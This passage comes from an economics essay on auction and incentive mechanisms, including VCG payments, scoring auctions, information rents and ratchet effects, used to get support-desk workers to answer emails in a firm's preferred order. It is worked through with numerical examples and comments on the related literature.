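Suppose the burden grows faster than the distance moved, so that h = (θ − γ)². Moving 2 units costs a worker $4, and moving 4 units costs him $16. Let the work be worth S = 20 − γ, and let the firm pay the winner what his order would have cost someone at the runner-up bid, (θ̄ − γ)². This payment meets both conditions, so the auction is still truthful. B wins against A's bid of 4:

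| B follows | His pay | His cost | B keeps | Value to the firm | The firm keeps | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the firm's order | $16 | $4 | $12 | $20 | $4 | $16 |
| his own order | $4 | $0 | $4 | $18 | $14 | $18 |

B is no longer indifferent. He makes $8 more by following the firm's order, so he follows it, although welfare would be higher if he kept his own. The firm pays him an extra $12 to comply and gains only $2 in value, so it would have been $10 better off if he had ignored its order.

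The payment is based on the costs of someone who starts 4 units away. That person would find the last two units very hard because he would already have moved two. B starts 2 units away and hasn't moved yet, so those two units are easy for him, and he keeps the difference between the payment and his own costs.

The penalty now matters too, because without it the formula can reward a worker for ignoring the firm. Suppose A bids 1, which makes B's 2 the runner-up bid, and then follows his own order. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the formula pays him (2 − 4)² = $4 for doing what he already wanted to do. Withholding his pay is enough to prevent this.

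If the first bit of compliance costs the most, the mistake is reversed. Let the cost be √(θ − γ) and the payment √(θ̄ − γ), with the same S. Complying costs B $1.41, so welfare is $18.59 if he follows the firm's order and $18 if he follows his own. But he keeps only 59 cents if he complies, against $1.41 if he doesn't, so he follows his own order. In both examples, he responds to the difference between his own costs and the runner-up's. The order's value to the firm can't affect his choice, because S doesn't appear in the payment.

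## Paying so that the selected agent prefers the best order

Under the original payment rule, B loses nothing by ignoring the firm's order, because his pay falls only by the amount he saves. The simplest remedy is to pay him only if he follows one specified order.

### Paying only for exact compliance

Suppose the firm asks each worker to name a price for answering the emails in the firm's order, [1,2,3,4]. The worker who names the lowest price gets the job. He receives the second-lowest price as a bonus if he follows the order exactly, and no bonus otherwise. This is Vickrey's procurement auction for a job that includes following the order, so a worker's best bid is the smallest bonus he would accept for following it.

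If each unit of distance costs $1, compliance costs A $4, B $2 and C $8. B wins and gets $4 for complying. After his own cost, he gains $2 if he complies and nothing if he follows his own order, so he now prefers to comply.

The firm doesn't need a measure of distance or anyone's cost function for this. In the earlier example where each unit cost A only 30 cents, to win, A had to lie about his distance. Here he wins with an honest bid of $1.20, and welfare is $18.80.

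Accidents also do less harm. If there is a 1% chance that a phone call upsets B's plans, he loses 4 cents on average, because he risks a $4 bonus rather than a $1,000 fine. But once he has done an email out of order, he has lost the bonus and has no reason to do the remaining emails in the firm's order.

As under the original rule, a false bid costs A nothing if the worst the firm can do is withhold the bonus. The firm can fix this by asking the winner for a small deposit, which he forfeits if he doesn't comply. If the deposit is $1, A loses $1 by bidding falsely.

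The exact-compliance auction is efficient if the firm's order is the best one whoever wins, after counting the worker's cost. If the worker's cost is $1 per unit, this holds as long as each unit costs the firm at least $1. If a unit costs the firm only 50 cents, the auction wastes effort because B complies and welfare is $18, but it would be $19 if he kept to his own order.

It can also pick the wrong worker. Suppose worker G disagrees with the firm only about the order of the last two emails. His order would cost the firm 50 cents, but he would want $3 to change it. B wins with his price of $2, and welfare is $18. If the firm had let G work in his own order, welfare would have been $19.50.

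### Paying for what the order is worth

A firm that doesn't know in advance which order is best can let the worker find it by basing his pay on what each order is worth to the firm. In the simplest version, the firm pays him the whole value, S(γ), which leaves it with nothing. He bears the compliance cost, so he keeps S(γ) − h(θ, γ), which is welfare, and he chooses the order that maximizes it.

Loeb and Magat proposed something similar for public utilities. If the regulator pays a utility its customers' total surplus, the utility will minimise its costs and set the right price. Sharkey (1979), in *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, thought this pure subsidy wholly unworkable. He saw considerable merit in a second version, which recovers money through a lump-sum tax or by making companies bid for the franchise, as long as the remaining subsidy is small.

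The firm can likewise take back a fixed sum without changing the worker's choice of order. To keep him honest, the sum must also not depend on his own report. The firm can meet both requirements by taking back an amount equal to the most welfare that it and the other workers could produce without him.

Let W(θ) be the most welfare that a worker at distance θ can produce, which is the maximum of S(γ) − h(θ, γ) over all γ up to θ. Workers report their distances as before, and the lowest report wins. The winner's pay is

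P = S(γ) − W(θ̄),

where θ̄ is again the runner-up bid. Four things follow.

1. *The winner chooses the best order.* He keeps S(γ) − h(θ, γ) − W(θ̄). The last term is fixed before he starts work, so he does best by maximising the rest, which is welfare.
2. *Honesty is a dominant strategy.* The most he can earn by winning is W(θ) − W(θ̄), and his report changes neither term. He wants to win if he can produce more welfare than the runner-up bid implies, and an honest report makes him win in just those cases.
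3. *No honest worker loses by taking part.* The losers get 0, and the winner gets W(θ) − W(θ̄), which is at least 0.
4. *The firm keeps W(θ̄) whatever the winner does.* It receives S(γ) and pays out S(γ) − W(θ̄).

The second and third points depend on W falling as θ rises, since otherwise the lowest report might not belong to the worker who can produce the most welfare. W does fall, for the same reason that the closest worker was the right choice in the original auction. A closer worker can reach whatever γ is best for a more distant one at a lower cost. If the limit γ ≤ θ rules that out, he can follow his own order at no cost and leave the firm better off.

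The table applies the payment to the examples from the original auction. A is the runner-up in each example, and each pair of figures shows what happens if B follows the firm's order or his own.

| Value S and cost h | Runner-up's welfare | B's pay (firm's order / his own) | B keeps (firm's order / his own) | B follows | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 − 3γ, θ − γ | $16 | $4 / −$2 | $2 / −$2 | the firm's | $18 |
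| 20 − γ/2, θ − γ | $18 | $2 / $1 | $0 / $1 | his own | $19 |
| 20 − γ, (θ − γ)² | $16 | $4 / $2 | $0 / $2 | his own | $18 |
| 20 − γ, √(θ − γ) | $18 | $2 / $0 | $0.59 / $0 | the firm's | $18.59 |

B picks the best order every time. In the third row, the original rule led him to comply even though doing so was wasteful. He now follows his own order and earns $2, and the firm keeps $16 instead of $4.

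In the first row, B would lose $4 by following his own order, the same amount by which welfare would fall. A 10-cent reluctance to look up the firm's order is no longer enough to change his choice, and neither is a small error in the firm's estimate of his costs. If two orders are equally good for him, they are equally good for welfare, so the mechanism doesn't depend on how he breaks ties.

### The objection to "standard" payments

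Dobakhshari and colleagues reject a payment that looks almost the same, S(γ) − Π*, where Π* is welfare under the socially optimal outcome. They call it the standard solution but say it violates their conditions for truthful reporting.

They are right about that payment. Π* is the best welfare *with* the winner present, which is $18 in the first row of the table. B would get $2 for complying, which costs him $2, so he would make no profit. Their second condition requires that a worker closer than the runner-up be able to make one. The firm would also have to calculate Π* from B's own report. If he reported 3 instead of 2, he would lower Π* to $17 and gain a dollar. He would therefore exaggerate, and if he guessed wrong about A's bid, he would lose the job to a worker who produces less welfare.

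W(θ̄) is the best welfare *without* the winner. B can't change it, and it leaves him a profit of $2. The resulting payment meets both their conditions, because the most B can earn, W(θ) − W(θ̄), is positive only when he is closer than the runner-up bid. So their mechanism already allowed this payment, and their proof of truthfulness covers it.

This payment scheme is a direct application of the VCG principle, though nobody seems to have published it as a solution to the problem of task order. The closest precedent, *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013), studies agents who may fail at a task and who privately know both their cost of attempting it and their chance of completing it. A payment based only on the reported chances would fail, because every agent would claim to be certain of success. The mechanism therefore bases payment on the outcome.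 It pays the winner the value of the task if she succeeds and zero if she fails, and in both cases subtracts the best expected welfare achievable without her.

In their example, a completed task is worth 210. One agent would certainly succeed at a cost of 100, which gives a welfare of 110. Another would succeed with 90% probability at a cost of 60, so her expected welfare is 189 − 60 = 129, and she wins. She receives 100 if she succeeds and pays 110 if she fails. After her cost, she gains 19 on average, the difference between 129 and 110, while the principal keeps 110 either way.

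Porter and colleagues add that their results still hold if agents can fail on purpose, because an agent's gain rises and falls with the welfare of the whole system. The support desk needs this property because its agents can also choose to depart from the order.

Porter and colleagues also show how to avoid a loss the firm could make under the original rule. In the earlier example where A stayed away, the firm paid B $8 for work worth $6. The remedy is to add a dummy agent who does no work and costs nothing, so the welfare without the winner can never be less than zero. At the support desk, this means treating unanswered emails as a rival bid. B then gets $6 for complying, and the firm breaks even.

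### Charging for the job in advance

In the first row of the table, B owes the firm $2 if he follows his own order. An employer who can't collect such a debt can set a minimum pay of zero. An honest B still complies, because he then keeps $2 rather than nothing. But the firm loses its guarantee, because it would have $14 rather than $16 if he followed his own order anyway. A could also win with a false bid and earn nothing, as in the exact-compliance auction, so a deposit would again be useful.

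Porter and colleagues warn that payments and fines may be very large when the winner is far more efficient than anyone else.

The firm can avoid chasing debts by selling the job in advance. *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (Sappington and Stiglitz, 1987) proposes that a government auction the right to produce a service, then pay the winner the full value of his output to the government. At the support desk, workers would bid for the right to receive S(γ). B would bid up to $18 and A up to $16. In a second-price auction, B pays $16 in advance and later collects $20 for the firm's order or $14 for his own, so he gains $4 or loses $2 before counting his cost, as in the table.

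In Sappington and Stiglitz's ideal setting, the bidders share the same beliefs about costs and the winner learns the true cost only later, so competition leaves him no expected profit. B keeps $2 because he already knows his own taste when he bids.

Sappington and Stiglitz knew of no major case in which anyone had used the procedure. Some of their reasons also apply to small jobs. Bidders may not have the money. If they dislike risk, the job may go to whoever minds it least rather than whoever would do the work at the lowest cost. A worker whose pay can fall by $6 because of the order of four emails may not want to bid.

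### Letting workers offer an order and a price

The runner-up payment shares a weakness with the original mechanism. To calculate W(θ̄), the firm has to know the cost function and assume that the cost depends only on two distances. That assumption can be wrong, as in the earlier example where C may have to move 6 places to get 4 closer to the firm's order.

The firm can avoid the problem by letting workers do the calculation themselves. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed auctions for government procurement in which companies bid on both price and quality, and the buyer ranks the bids by a scoring rule. In the *second-score* version, the winner has to match the score of the second-best bid. If the order of the emails takes the place of quality, the auction works like this:

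1. The firm publishes what each order is worth to it.
2. Each worker offers an order and a price. His score is the value of the order minus the price.
3. The highest score wins. The winner may follow any order he likes, and his pay is the value of that order minus the second-best score.

A worker's best bid is to offer the order whose value to the firm most exceeds its cost to him, at a price equal to that cost. Suppose this difference is k and the best rival score is s. If he wins, he will choose that order whatever s is, and he will keep k − s. He therefore wants to win if k is above s, and his honest offer does win in that case because its score is exactly k. The same argument applies to Vickrey's auction.

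The second-best score is the runner-up's welfare, so the payment is the same as before. But the firm no longer needs a measure of distance or an assumption about the form of the workers' costs. It sees only one order and one price from each worker.

For example, suppose each email takes an hour, the weights are $8, $4, $2 and $1, and the finished work is worth $30 in the firm's order. After subtracting the extra cost of delay, the work is worth $29 in the order [1,2,4,3], $26 in B's own order and $25 in A's. Doing the outage before the invoice costs A only 10 cents, but he would pay $3.50 to avoid doing the bug report before the suggestion. B disagrees with the firm only about the first two emails, and giving way costs him $2. C would have to reverse six pairs, and each reversal costs him $1.

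| Worker | Order offered | Value to the firm | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1,2,4,3] | $29 | $0.10 | $28.90 |
| B | [1,2,3,4] | $30 | $2 | $28 |
| C | [1,2,3,4] | $30 | $6 | $24 |

A wins and has to match B's score of $28. The order he offered pays him $1, which leaves him 90 cents after his costs. The firm's preferred order would pay him $2 but cost him $3.60, and under his own preferred order he would owe the firm $3. So he gives way on the pair of tasks whose order matters to the firm, but keeps his preferred order for the pair that matters to him.

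The original auction would have chosen B, because B's distance is 2 and A's is 4. The exact-compliance auction would also have chosen B, at a price of $3.60, leaving the firm with $26.40 instead of $28.

Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, prove that this advantage is general. A buyer who scores bids by her true preferences does better than one who fixes the specification and chooses on price alone. Under second-price rules, she can't do worse because each bidder who may choose his own order can offer at least as good a score as he could with the order fixed. The second-best score, which is what the buyer keeps, therefore can't be lower.

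### When costs change after the bidding

In a second-score auction, the winner has to match a score but isn't tied to the order he offered. Asker and Cantillon see this as an advantage if suppliers are unsure of their costs when they bid. Suppose A finds on the day that doing the bug report before the suggestion would cost him only 50 cents. He can switch to the firm's order, collect $2 and keep $1.40 after costs of 60 cents. The firm still gets $28.

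The rule adjusts to changes in the worker's costs, but not to news about what an order is worth to the firm. If A discovers that the bug report describes the same fault as the outage, and that the customer is about to cancel, the published values won't reward him for answering the report sooner.

### Scoring auctions for highways

Highway departments in the United States use a form of scoring auction called A+B bidding. A contractor offers a price and a number of days, and the department scores the bid by adding a charge for each day to the price. The charge reflects the cost of delays to drivers. If it is $20,000 a day, a bid of $10 million and 200 days counts as $14 million and loses to a bid of $10.5 million and 150 days, which counts as $13.5 million. According to Asker and Cantillon, 38 states were using the method by 2003 for large projects where time was critical.

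In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Bajari and Lewis compared similar highway contracts in California from 2003 to 2008, some with scoring and some without. In the later version, they report that contractors finished the scored contracts 30–40% faster, and that commuters gained more than the state paid in higher procurement costs. In the working paper, they estimate that the policy raised commuters' surplus by $359 million relative to contractors' costs, or 6.8% of the total contract value, and that the best policy would have raised it by $1.52 billion.

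These results concern how fast companies finish a job, not the order in which a person does several. They are still encouraging because they show that bidders respond when a buyer assigns a monetary value to something besides the bid price. But a highway contractor can afford to prepare a careful bid and absorb a penalty, while a support worker bidding on an afternoon's emails may not think a careful bid is worth the effort.

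### What the firm must see, know and promise

The exact-compliance auction, the runner-up payment and the scoring auction all require an order that both sides can verify. Time stamps are usually enough, but a worker can produce the right time stamps without doing what the firm wants. He might send the customer with the outage a one-line reply, so that the log shows the outage as answered first, and then turn to the invoice. Asker and Cantillon point out that contracts can create perverse incentives when they cover only some aspects of quality.

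It helps that a worker at the support desk can't hide which order he followed, even though he can hide what that order costs him. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), which develops a second-price auction for data, finds that sellers bid their true costs when the buyer knows the quality of the data, but that second-score auctions become difficult in general when only the seller knows it.

The firm also has to know S. For an exact-compliance auction, it needs only to be sure that its own order is worth insisting on, but for the runner-up payment and the scoring auction, it has to know how much worse each of the other orders is. It needs to know the total value of the finished work only to decide whether the job is worth doing. If it overstates the value of every order by $100, the runner-up's welfare also rises by $100 and the winner's pay stays the same.

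Errors in the differences do matter. A firm that thinks each unit of distance costs it $3 when the true figure is 50 cents will induce B to comply, and welfare will be $18 instead of $19. Sappington and Stiglitz note that a buyer may not know her own valuation because the product is new or because she acts for many people who disagree. For instance, the sales team and the engineers may give very different figures for the cost of an hour's delay to the bug report.

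Finally, the firm has to keep its word. Once A has won the scoring auction, the firm could save 50 cents by claiming that his order is worth $28.50 to it rather than $29. It could also save 80 cents by inventing a rival with a score of $28.80. If workers expect such tricks, they lose their reason to bid honestly. Publishing the values before the bidding prevents the first trick, and Vickrey's trusted third party can prevent the second.

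In public procurement, the law often makes the call for tenders binding. Asker and Cantillon suggest that a private buyer could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and have an independent auditor enforce it, or could rely on repeated dealings. A support desk that holds an auction every week has some reason to follow its own rules, because workers who catch it breaking them will change their bids next time.

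## Limiting what the agents earn from their private knowledge

When the firm pays for what each order is worth, B earns $2 above his cost, because only he knows how low that cost is. Economists call this an *information rent*. Information rents don't reduce welfare, since payments cancel out, but a firm that cares only about its own profit will want to limit them. Doing so usually reduces welfare.

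### Naming a price

Suppose only one worker is available. Full compliance is worth $10 to the firm, and his cost of complying is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $8. The firm names a price, and he accepts or rejects it.

| Price | Chance that he accepts | Firm's average profit | Worker's average rent | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 100% | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| $6 | 75% | $3.00 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
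| $5 | 62.5% | $3.125 | $1.56 | $4.69 |
| $4 | 50% | $3.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |

Welfare is highest when the firm offers $8, because the worker always accepts and his compliance is always worth more than it costs. The firm itself does best by offering $5, although the worker then refuses three times in eight, and each refusal loses between $2 and $5 of welfare.

To see why $5 is best, let F(p) be the chance that the worker's cost is below the price p, and f(p) the density of costs at p. Raising the price slightly makes him a little more likely to accept, which would earn the firm 10 − p, but the firm also pays more if he would have accepted anyway. The two effects balance when 10 − p = F(p)/f(p). Here F/f equals p, so 10 − p = p and the best price is $5. The sum p + F/f is the "virtual cost" that determined the order of tasks in the research projects.

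In an auction, the firm can use the same figure as a *reserve price*, the most it will pay whatever the bids are. The best reserve is still $5, however many workers bid. Raising it by a cent matters in only two cases. Either no worker's cost was below the old reserve and at least one worker's is below the new one, or exactly one worker's cost was below the old reserve, so the reserve sets his pay. Extra bidders change the probability of both cases by the same factor.

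*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) solves the general problem for someone selling a single object. When similar bidders know their own values, an ordinary auction with the right reserve price brings the seller the highest expected profit of any mechanism. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts) shows that the seller's problem is virtually identical to the problem of a monopolist who charges different prices in different markets. The firm here keeps down the price it pays by hiring too seldom, much as a monopolist keeps its price up by selling too little.

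How well a reserve price works depends on how accurately the firm estimates the workers' costs. If those costs actually lie between $4 and $8, a price of $5 attracts one worker in four and yields $1.25 on average. The best price would be $7, which yields $2.25, and even $8 would yield $2.

### False moral hazard

The firm can ask a worker whose compliance is expensive for a bit less of it, instead of refusing to hire him. This problem has the same form as the procurement model in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986). A regulator sees what a project costs but not why. The cost depends on the company's initial efficiency and its effort to save money. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, write this as C = θ − e, where θ is higher for less efficient companies and e is effort.

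At the support desk, γ = θ − e, where e is the distance the worker moves towards the firm's order.

Laffont and Martimort call hidden effort of this kind "false moral hazard", because the agent's type and the result together determine his effort. If the firm knew that B's θ was 2, it could ask for γ = 0 and pay him exactly what that costs him, or nothing if he delivered anything else, so he would earn no rent.

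With real moral hazard, a worker can earn a rent even when the firm knows his type. Suppose an effort that costs him $10 raises his chance of success from 25% to 75%, and the firm can't charge him for failure. The firm has to pay him $20 for success, since otherwise the extra 50 percentage points aren't worth the effort. He then gets $15 on average, $5 more than his cost. In the simplest model that Laffont and Martimort give of both problems together, this $5 would come on top of the information rent. The support desk has to deal only with the information rent.

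### How much disorder to tolerate

Let ψ(e) be the cost of moving a distance e, and suppose each further step costs more than the last. Since a closer worker can match a more distant one's result at a lower cost, he could also collect the same pay. The firm's best contract follows in four steps:

1. Someone slightly closer than θ can copy the result of a worker at θ and save ψ′(e) per unit of the difference, where e is the effort the firm wants at θ. His rent has to be higher by at least this amount, or he will do the copying.
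2. The most distant worker whom the firm hires earns no rent. A worker at θ therefore earns the sum of these savings over all the distances between him and that worker.
3. A higher ψ′(e) at θ thus raises the rent of everyone who is closer, a share F(θ) of all workers. On average, the firm pays (F/f)ψ′(e) in rent.
4. For each θ, the firm chooses the e that maximises S(θ − e) − ψ(e) − (F/f)ψ′(e). Setting the derivative to zero gives

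−S′(γ) = ψ′(e) + (F/f)ψ″(e).

The left side is the value to the firm of one more unit of effort, and ψ′(e) is the worker's cost of providing it. The last term is the extra rent the firm would have to pay closer workers. Without this term, the condition would give the effort that maximises welfare.

Suppose the cost is e²/2, the value of the work is 20 − 3γ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Then F/f = θ, and the condition becomes 3 = e + θ. For B, whose θ is 2, the best effort for the firm is 1. Welfare would be highest if he moved the full 2, because even the last bit of movement costs him only $2 a unit and is worth $3. The firm accepts some disorder from B to save on the agents' rent.

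| Worker's distance, θ | Effort that maximises welfare | Effort that maximises profit | Realised misalignment, γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (B) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (A) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 (C) | 3 | not hired | none |

Workers whose own order is within 1.5 of the firm's comply fully, since few people are closer and could copy them. Workers beyond 3 keep their own order, and the firm turns away those beyond about 6.7, because their work in their own order has negative value.

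The firm can achieve all this by paying a bonus of (3 − γ)²/4 for any γ up to 3 and no bonus above 3. If B complies fully, he gets $2.25 at a cost of $2. If he stops at γ = 1, he gets $1 at a cost of 50 cents. His own order would earn him 25 cents for no effort. He does best at γ = 1, where he keeps 50 cents.

The savings are large. To get the most efficient effort from every possible worker, the firm would have to let B keep $17.50 of the $18 he creates, and it would make 50 cents whichever worker it hired. With the bonus, its average profit is $8.61, but average welfare falls from $11.94 to $9.04.

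With a linear cost, as in the case that Dobakhshari and colleagues solve, the firm may give up on compliance. Suppose each unit of distance costs the worker $1 and the firm $1.50. Compliance always raises welfare, but a bonus of b attracts everyone within a distance of b. These workers are b/2 away on average, so their own orders would have cost the firm only 0.75b. The firm would pay b to save 0.75b, so it does better to offer no bonus.

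### What competition changes

When several workers bid, the firm can choose the closest, and the runner-up's bid limits what the winner earns. The firm should still ask the winner for the same effort as if he were the only bidder. This is the main lesson of Laffont and Tirole's *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (1987), the auction version of the procurement model. Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree call it a separation property in *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* (2021).

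For example, more effort from a worker at distance 4 benefits the firm only if he wins. It also raises the rent of closer workers, but only to the extent that they could win by claiming to be at distance 4. More competition makes a bid from distance 4 less likely to win, so the benefit and the added rent shrink in the same proportion, and the best level of effort doesn't change.

In the auction designed by Laffont and Tirole, honest bidding is a dominant strategy and the winner gets a linear contract. His own bid determines how much of the cost he bears, and the runner-up's bid affects only the fixed part of his pay. At the support desk, B would get 2 − γ dollars if he were the only bidder, and 1.875 − γ if the runner-up bid 2.5. He loses $1 for each unit of disorder in both cases, so he still chooses γ = 1, but his rent falls from 50 to 37.5 cents. In *Auctioning incentive contracts*, Branco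 finds that the main features of the model still hold when bidders share a common cost that nobody knows when they bid.

The separation fails if effort comes before the bidding, as in the advertising auctions of Bu and colleagues, where the best reward for quality depends on the number of bidders. It also fails when the moral hazard is real. In the model of Chakraborty and colleagues, a contractor may succeed even if he makes little effort, and the buyer can't fine him for failure. An inefficient contractor is then tempted to claim to be efficient, win the job and slack off. To prevent this, the buyer has to make bidding honestly profitable enough that he prefers it. The more rivals he has, the less often an honest bid wins, so the more the buyer must offer him when it does.

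Beyond a certain number of bidders, the buyer can lose more from this than she saves through competition. Chakraborty and colleagues find that she may then do better to limit the number of bidders, or sometimes to pick a less efficient one. They cite a newspaper report that companies providing care for elderly people in Britain bid low to win contracts and then cut quality. The support desk faces a similar risk if workers can follow the right order but write careless replies.

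### When only one worker bids

If the firm receives only one serious bid, no competing bid limits the winner's pay. The firm can tell this is happening if the reserve price repeatedly determines what it pays.

A reserve price limits what workers earn from their private knowledge, but a manager's time is better spent recruiting a second bidder than calculating the reserve. *Auctions versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, selling a company by auction with no reserve price is more profitable than the best possible negotiation with one bidder fewer, as long as the bidders' information is independent. The same is true in the earlier example. With one worker and the best price, the firm makes $3.125 on average. With two workers and no reserve, it makes $4.67, and adding the $5 reserve raises this only to $4.95.

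The firm also has to stick to its price. If the only worker refuses $5, the firm infers that his cost is between $5 and $8, and its best new offer is $7.50. A worker whose cost is $4 will also refuse the $5 if he expects the higher offer.

### When the bidders collude

A lower reserve price reduces what bidders can gain by paying a rival to stay out. Suppose two workers have compliance costs of $2 and $4. If the second stays out, the first gets the reserve price instead of $4. The two then have an extra $4 to share if the reserve is $8, but only $1 if it is $5.

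The second-price rule makes such a deal easy to keep. To break his promise and win, the second worker would have to bid below $2, and he would then lose money. If the firm instead paid the winner his own bid, the first worker would have to bid nearly $5 to profit from the deal, and the second could undercut him at $4.90 and make 90 cents. Deals would be harder to keep, but honest bidding would no longer be a dominant strategy.

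Open auctions, where the price moves in rounds, also let bidders signal to each other and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. Klemperer (2002) describes a sale of German radio spectrum in which Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz for half the blocks. A 10% raise would bring that to about 20 million, and T-Mobil took the bid as an offer to split the spectrum at that price. It bid 20 million on those blocks and didn't compete for the others. The auction closed after two rounds, and each company got half the blocks at the same low price.

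Sealed bids remove this means of communication, though workers who share an office can still talk. The firm should be suspicious if the same few people take turns winning, or if the losing bids are always above the reserve. If the firm estimates from its logs that following its order would cost A about $4, but he asks for $9 every week, he may have an arrangement with the winner.

### When the firm hires again

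B's choice of γ = 1 reveals that he is at distance 2, because only a worker at that distance would choose it. If the firm uses this information next week, it will ask him for full compliance and pay him exactly the $2 that complying costs him, so his rent disappears.

Suppose B instead behaves like a worker at distance 2.1. He chooses γ = 1.2, gets a bonus of 81 cents at a cost of 32 cents, and keeps 49 cents instead of 50. The following week the firm offers him $2.205 for full compliance, which is what compliance would cost a worker at 2.1. It still costs B $2, so he makes about 20 cents in return for the one cent he gave up the week before.

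Agents who do well today face tougher terms tomorrow, so they hold back. This is called the *ratchet effect*. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) proves that if a company's efficiency can take any value in a range and the regulator can't commit to future terms, no first-period contract will make companies at every efficiency level produce different results. If the regulator paid efficient companies more for revealing themselves, a slightly less efficient company would copy them, take the money and quit before the terms got tougher.

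Workers with different tastes will bunch, meaning they produce the same result. The firm should be suspicious if workers had quite different preferences in its logs from before the scheme, yet all now deliver the same γ. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

Laffont and Tirole find that when agents differ only a little, the principal should accept a lot of bunching, for example by setting one target for everyone. The effort then falls on the wrong people. If everyone must deliver γ = 1, B moves one unit and A moves three, whereas under the one-week bonus B moved one and A moved none.

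The remedy is for the firm to commit to repeating the same terms and not using what it learns. Laffont and Tirole note that a regulator who can make such a commitment does best by offering the same scheme twice. The promise is hard to keep because the firm must pay B a rent it knows it could avoid. A new manager may also not feel bound by it, just as a government can't bind its successors. A contract for the whole year would help. In a plain auction for exact compliance, a third party could collect the bids and tell the firm only who won and what to pay him.

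### Does the budget balance?

Dobakhshari and colleagues leave open whether a mechanism for task order can also be *budget balanced*, meaning that the payments add up to zero without outside money. The answer depends on whether the firm counts as a participant.

If the firm funds all of the worker's pay, the budget always balances, but the firm can still lose money under the original rule. It avoids losses if it pays for the value of the order and treats unanswered emails as a rival bid.

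If the firm isn't counted as a party to the payments, the workers would have to pay one another. Their payments would add up to zero, but the winner would still bear his compliance cost, so the workers as a group would lose that amount. At least one of them would be worse off for taking part, so this can't work when participation is voluntary.

Dobakhshari and colleagues cite two impossibility results that might seem to rule out a balanced budget, and suggest that they may not hold for this kind of problem. Neither result is mainly about budgets. Myerson's 1983 paper concerns a principal who has private information when she chooses the mechanism, but here everyone knows which order is wanted and what it is worth. A 1979 paper by Green and Laffont concerns groups of agents who coordinate their reports, so it matters here as a warning about collusion.

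The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is more relevant here. It applies when a buyer and a seller each privately know their own value and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. In that case, no voluntary mechanism can bring about all the worthwhile trades and no others without a subsidy. For instance, suppose compliance is worth $6 to the firm and costs the worker $2, and each knows only their own figure. To make both report honestly, a VCG mechanism would charge the firm $2 and pay the worker $6, and somebody else would have to provide the missing $4.

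The theorem doesn't apply as long as the firm's values are public. It could apply if the firm alone knew what an order was worth to it, because the firm would then be tempted to understate the value to pay less. Even then, a fixed price would work if compliance were certain to be worth more than it costs. If the value is always at least $10 and the cost never more than $8, both sides gain at a price of $9.

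## Dividing the tasks among several agents

So far one worker has had to answer all four emails. Dobakhshari and colleagues also propose two mechanisms for dividing tasks among several workers. The first, M1, assumes that winning one task doesn't change how a worker feels about the others. In the second, M2, each task a worker wins brings his wishes about the next one closer to the firm's.

### One auction for each task

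M1 repeats the single-agent auction for every task. A worker's misalignment on a task is the number of places between where the firm wants the task and where he would put it. Each worker reports his misalignment, and the one with the lowest report wins the task. With a linear cost, the winner's pay is the runner-up's report minus the realised misalignment on that task.

| Email | A's misalignment | B's misalignment | C's misalignment | Winner |
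|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 1 | 1 | 3 | A or B |
| Invoice | 1 | 1 | 1 | anyone |
| Bug report | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Suggestion | 1 | 0 | 3 | B |

Workers still do best by reporting honestly, because each worker's total earnings are the sum of what he makes in each auction, and his report in one has no effect on the others. The original mechanism's flaw also remains, so the worker who wins an email has no clear reason to put it where the firm wants it.

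### Two workers, two first places

M1 uses positions from a single sequence of four emails, but two people who share the work each follow their own sequence. If the ties in the table go to A, he gets the outage and the invoice, and B gets the bug report and the suggestion. B starts on the bug report straight away. It is first in his sequence but the firm wanted it third, so his realised misalignment is 2. He honestly reported 0, so he faces the penalty for ending up more misaligned than he reported. To avoid the penalty, he would have to wait until A had answered two emails.

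Counting positions in a shared log of all replies doesn't help much. A and B may finish their first emails at the same time and both claim first place, and B's later positions would depend on how fast A works. If each worker counts only his own emails, anyone who wins a single email always does it first, whatever order he preferred.

M1 also doesn't account for how dividing the work can remove the effect of a disagreement. Suppose two workers share A's taste, so each would do the invoice, the outage, the suggestion and the bug report in that order. Both have a misalignment of 1 on every email. If one takes the outage and the suggestion and the other takes the invoice and the bug report, each can follow A's order without doing any two emails the wrong way round. If each email takes an hour and the weights are $8 for the outage, $4 for the invoice, $2 for the bug report and $1 for the suggestion,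 the cost of delay is 8×1 + 4×1 + 2×2 + 1×2 = $18, the lowest possible with two workers.

### When one task changes the next

In M2, a worker has two figures for every task after the first. The low one, θ̃, applies if he did the task before it, and the high one, θ̂, applies if he didn't. Earlier tasks make no difference. Say two workers, J and L, have these figures:

| | J | L |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3 | 2 |
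| Task 2, if he did task 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task 2, if he didn't | 5 | 5 |

Under M1, J can now do better by lying. If he tells the truth, he loses task 1 to L and then loses task 2 too, because he reports 5 and L reports 1. If he instead reports 1 for task 1, he wins it and is paid $2 for compliance that costs him $3. He then also wins task 2, where he is paid $5 for compliance that costs him $1, so he makes $3 overall.

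Dobakhshari and colleagues give a similar example in general terms. A worker gains by underbidding if he saves more on the second task, θ̂₂ − θ̃₂, than he loses on the first, θ₁ − θ̄₁, where θ̄₁ is the best rival report. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

M2 therefore looks one task ahead:

- A worker who will also get task k+1 wins task k if θₖ + θ̃ₖ₊₁ < θ̄ₖ + θ̂ₖ₊₁. His pay for task k is θ̄ₖ + θ̂ₖ₊₁ − θ̃ₖ₊₁.
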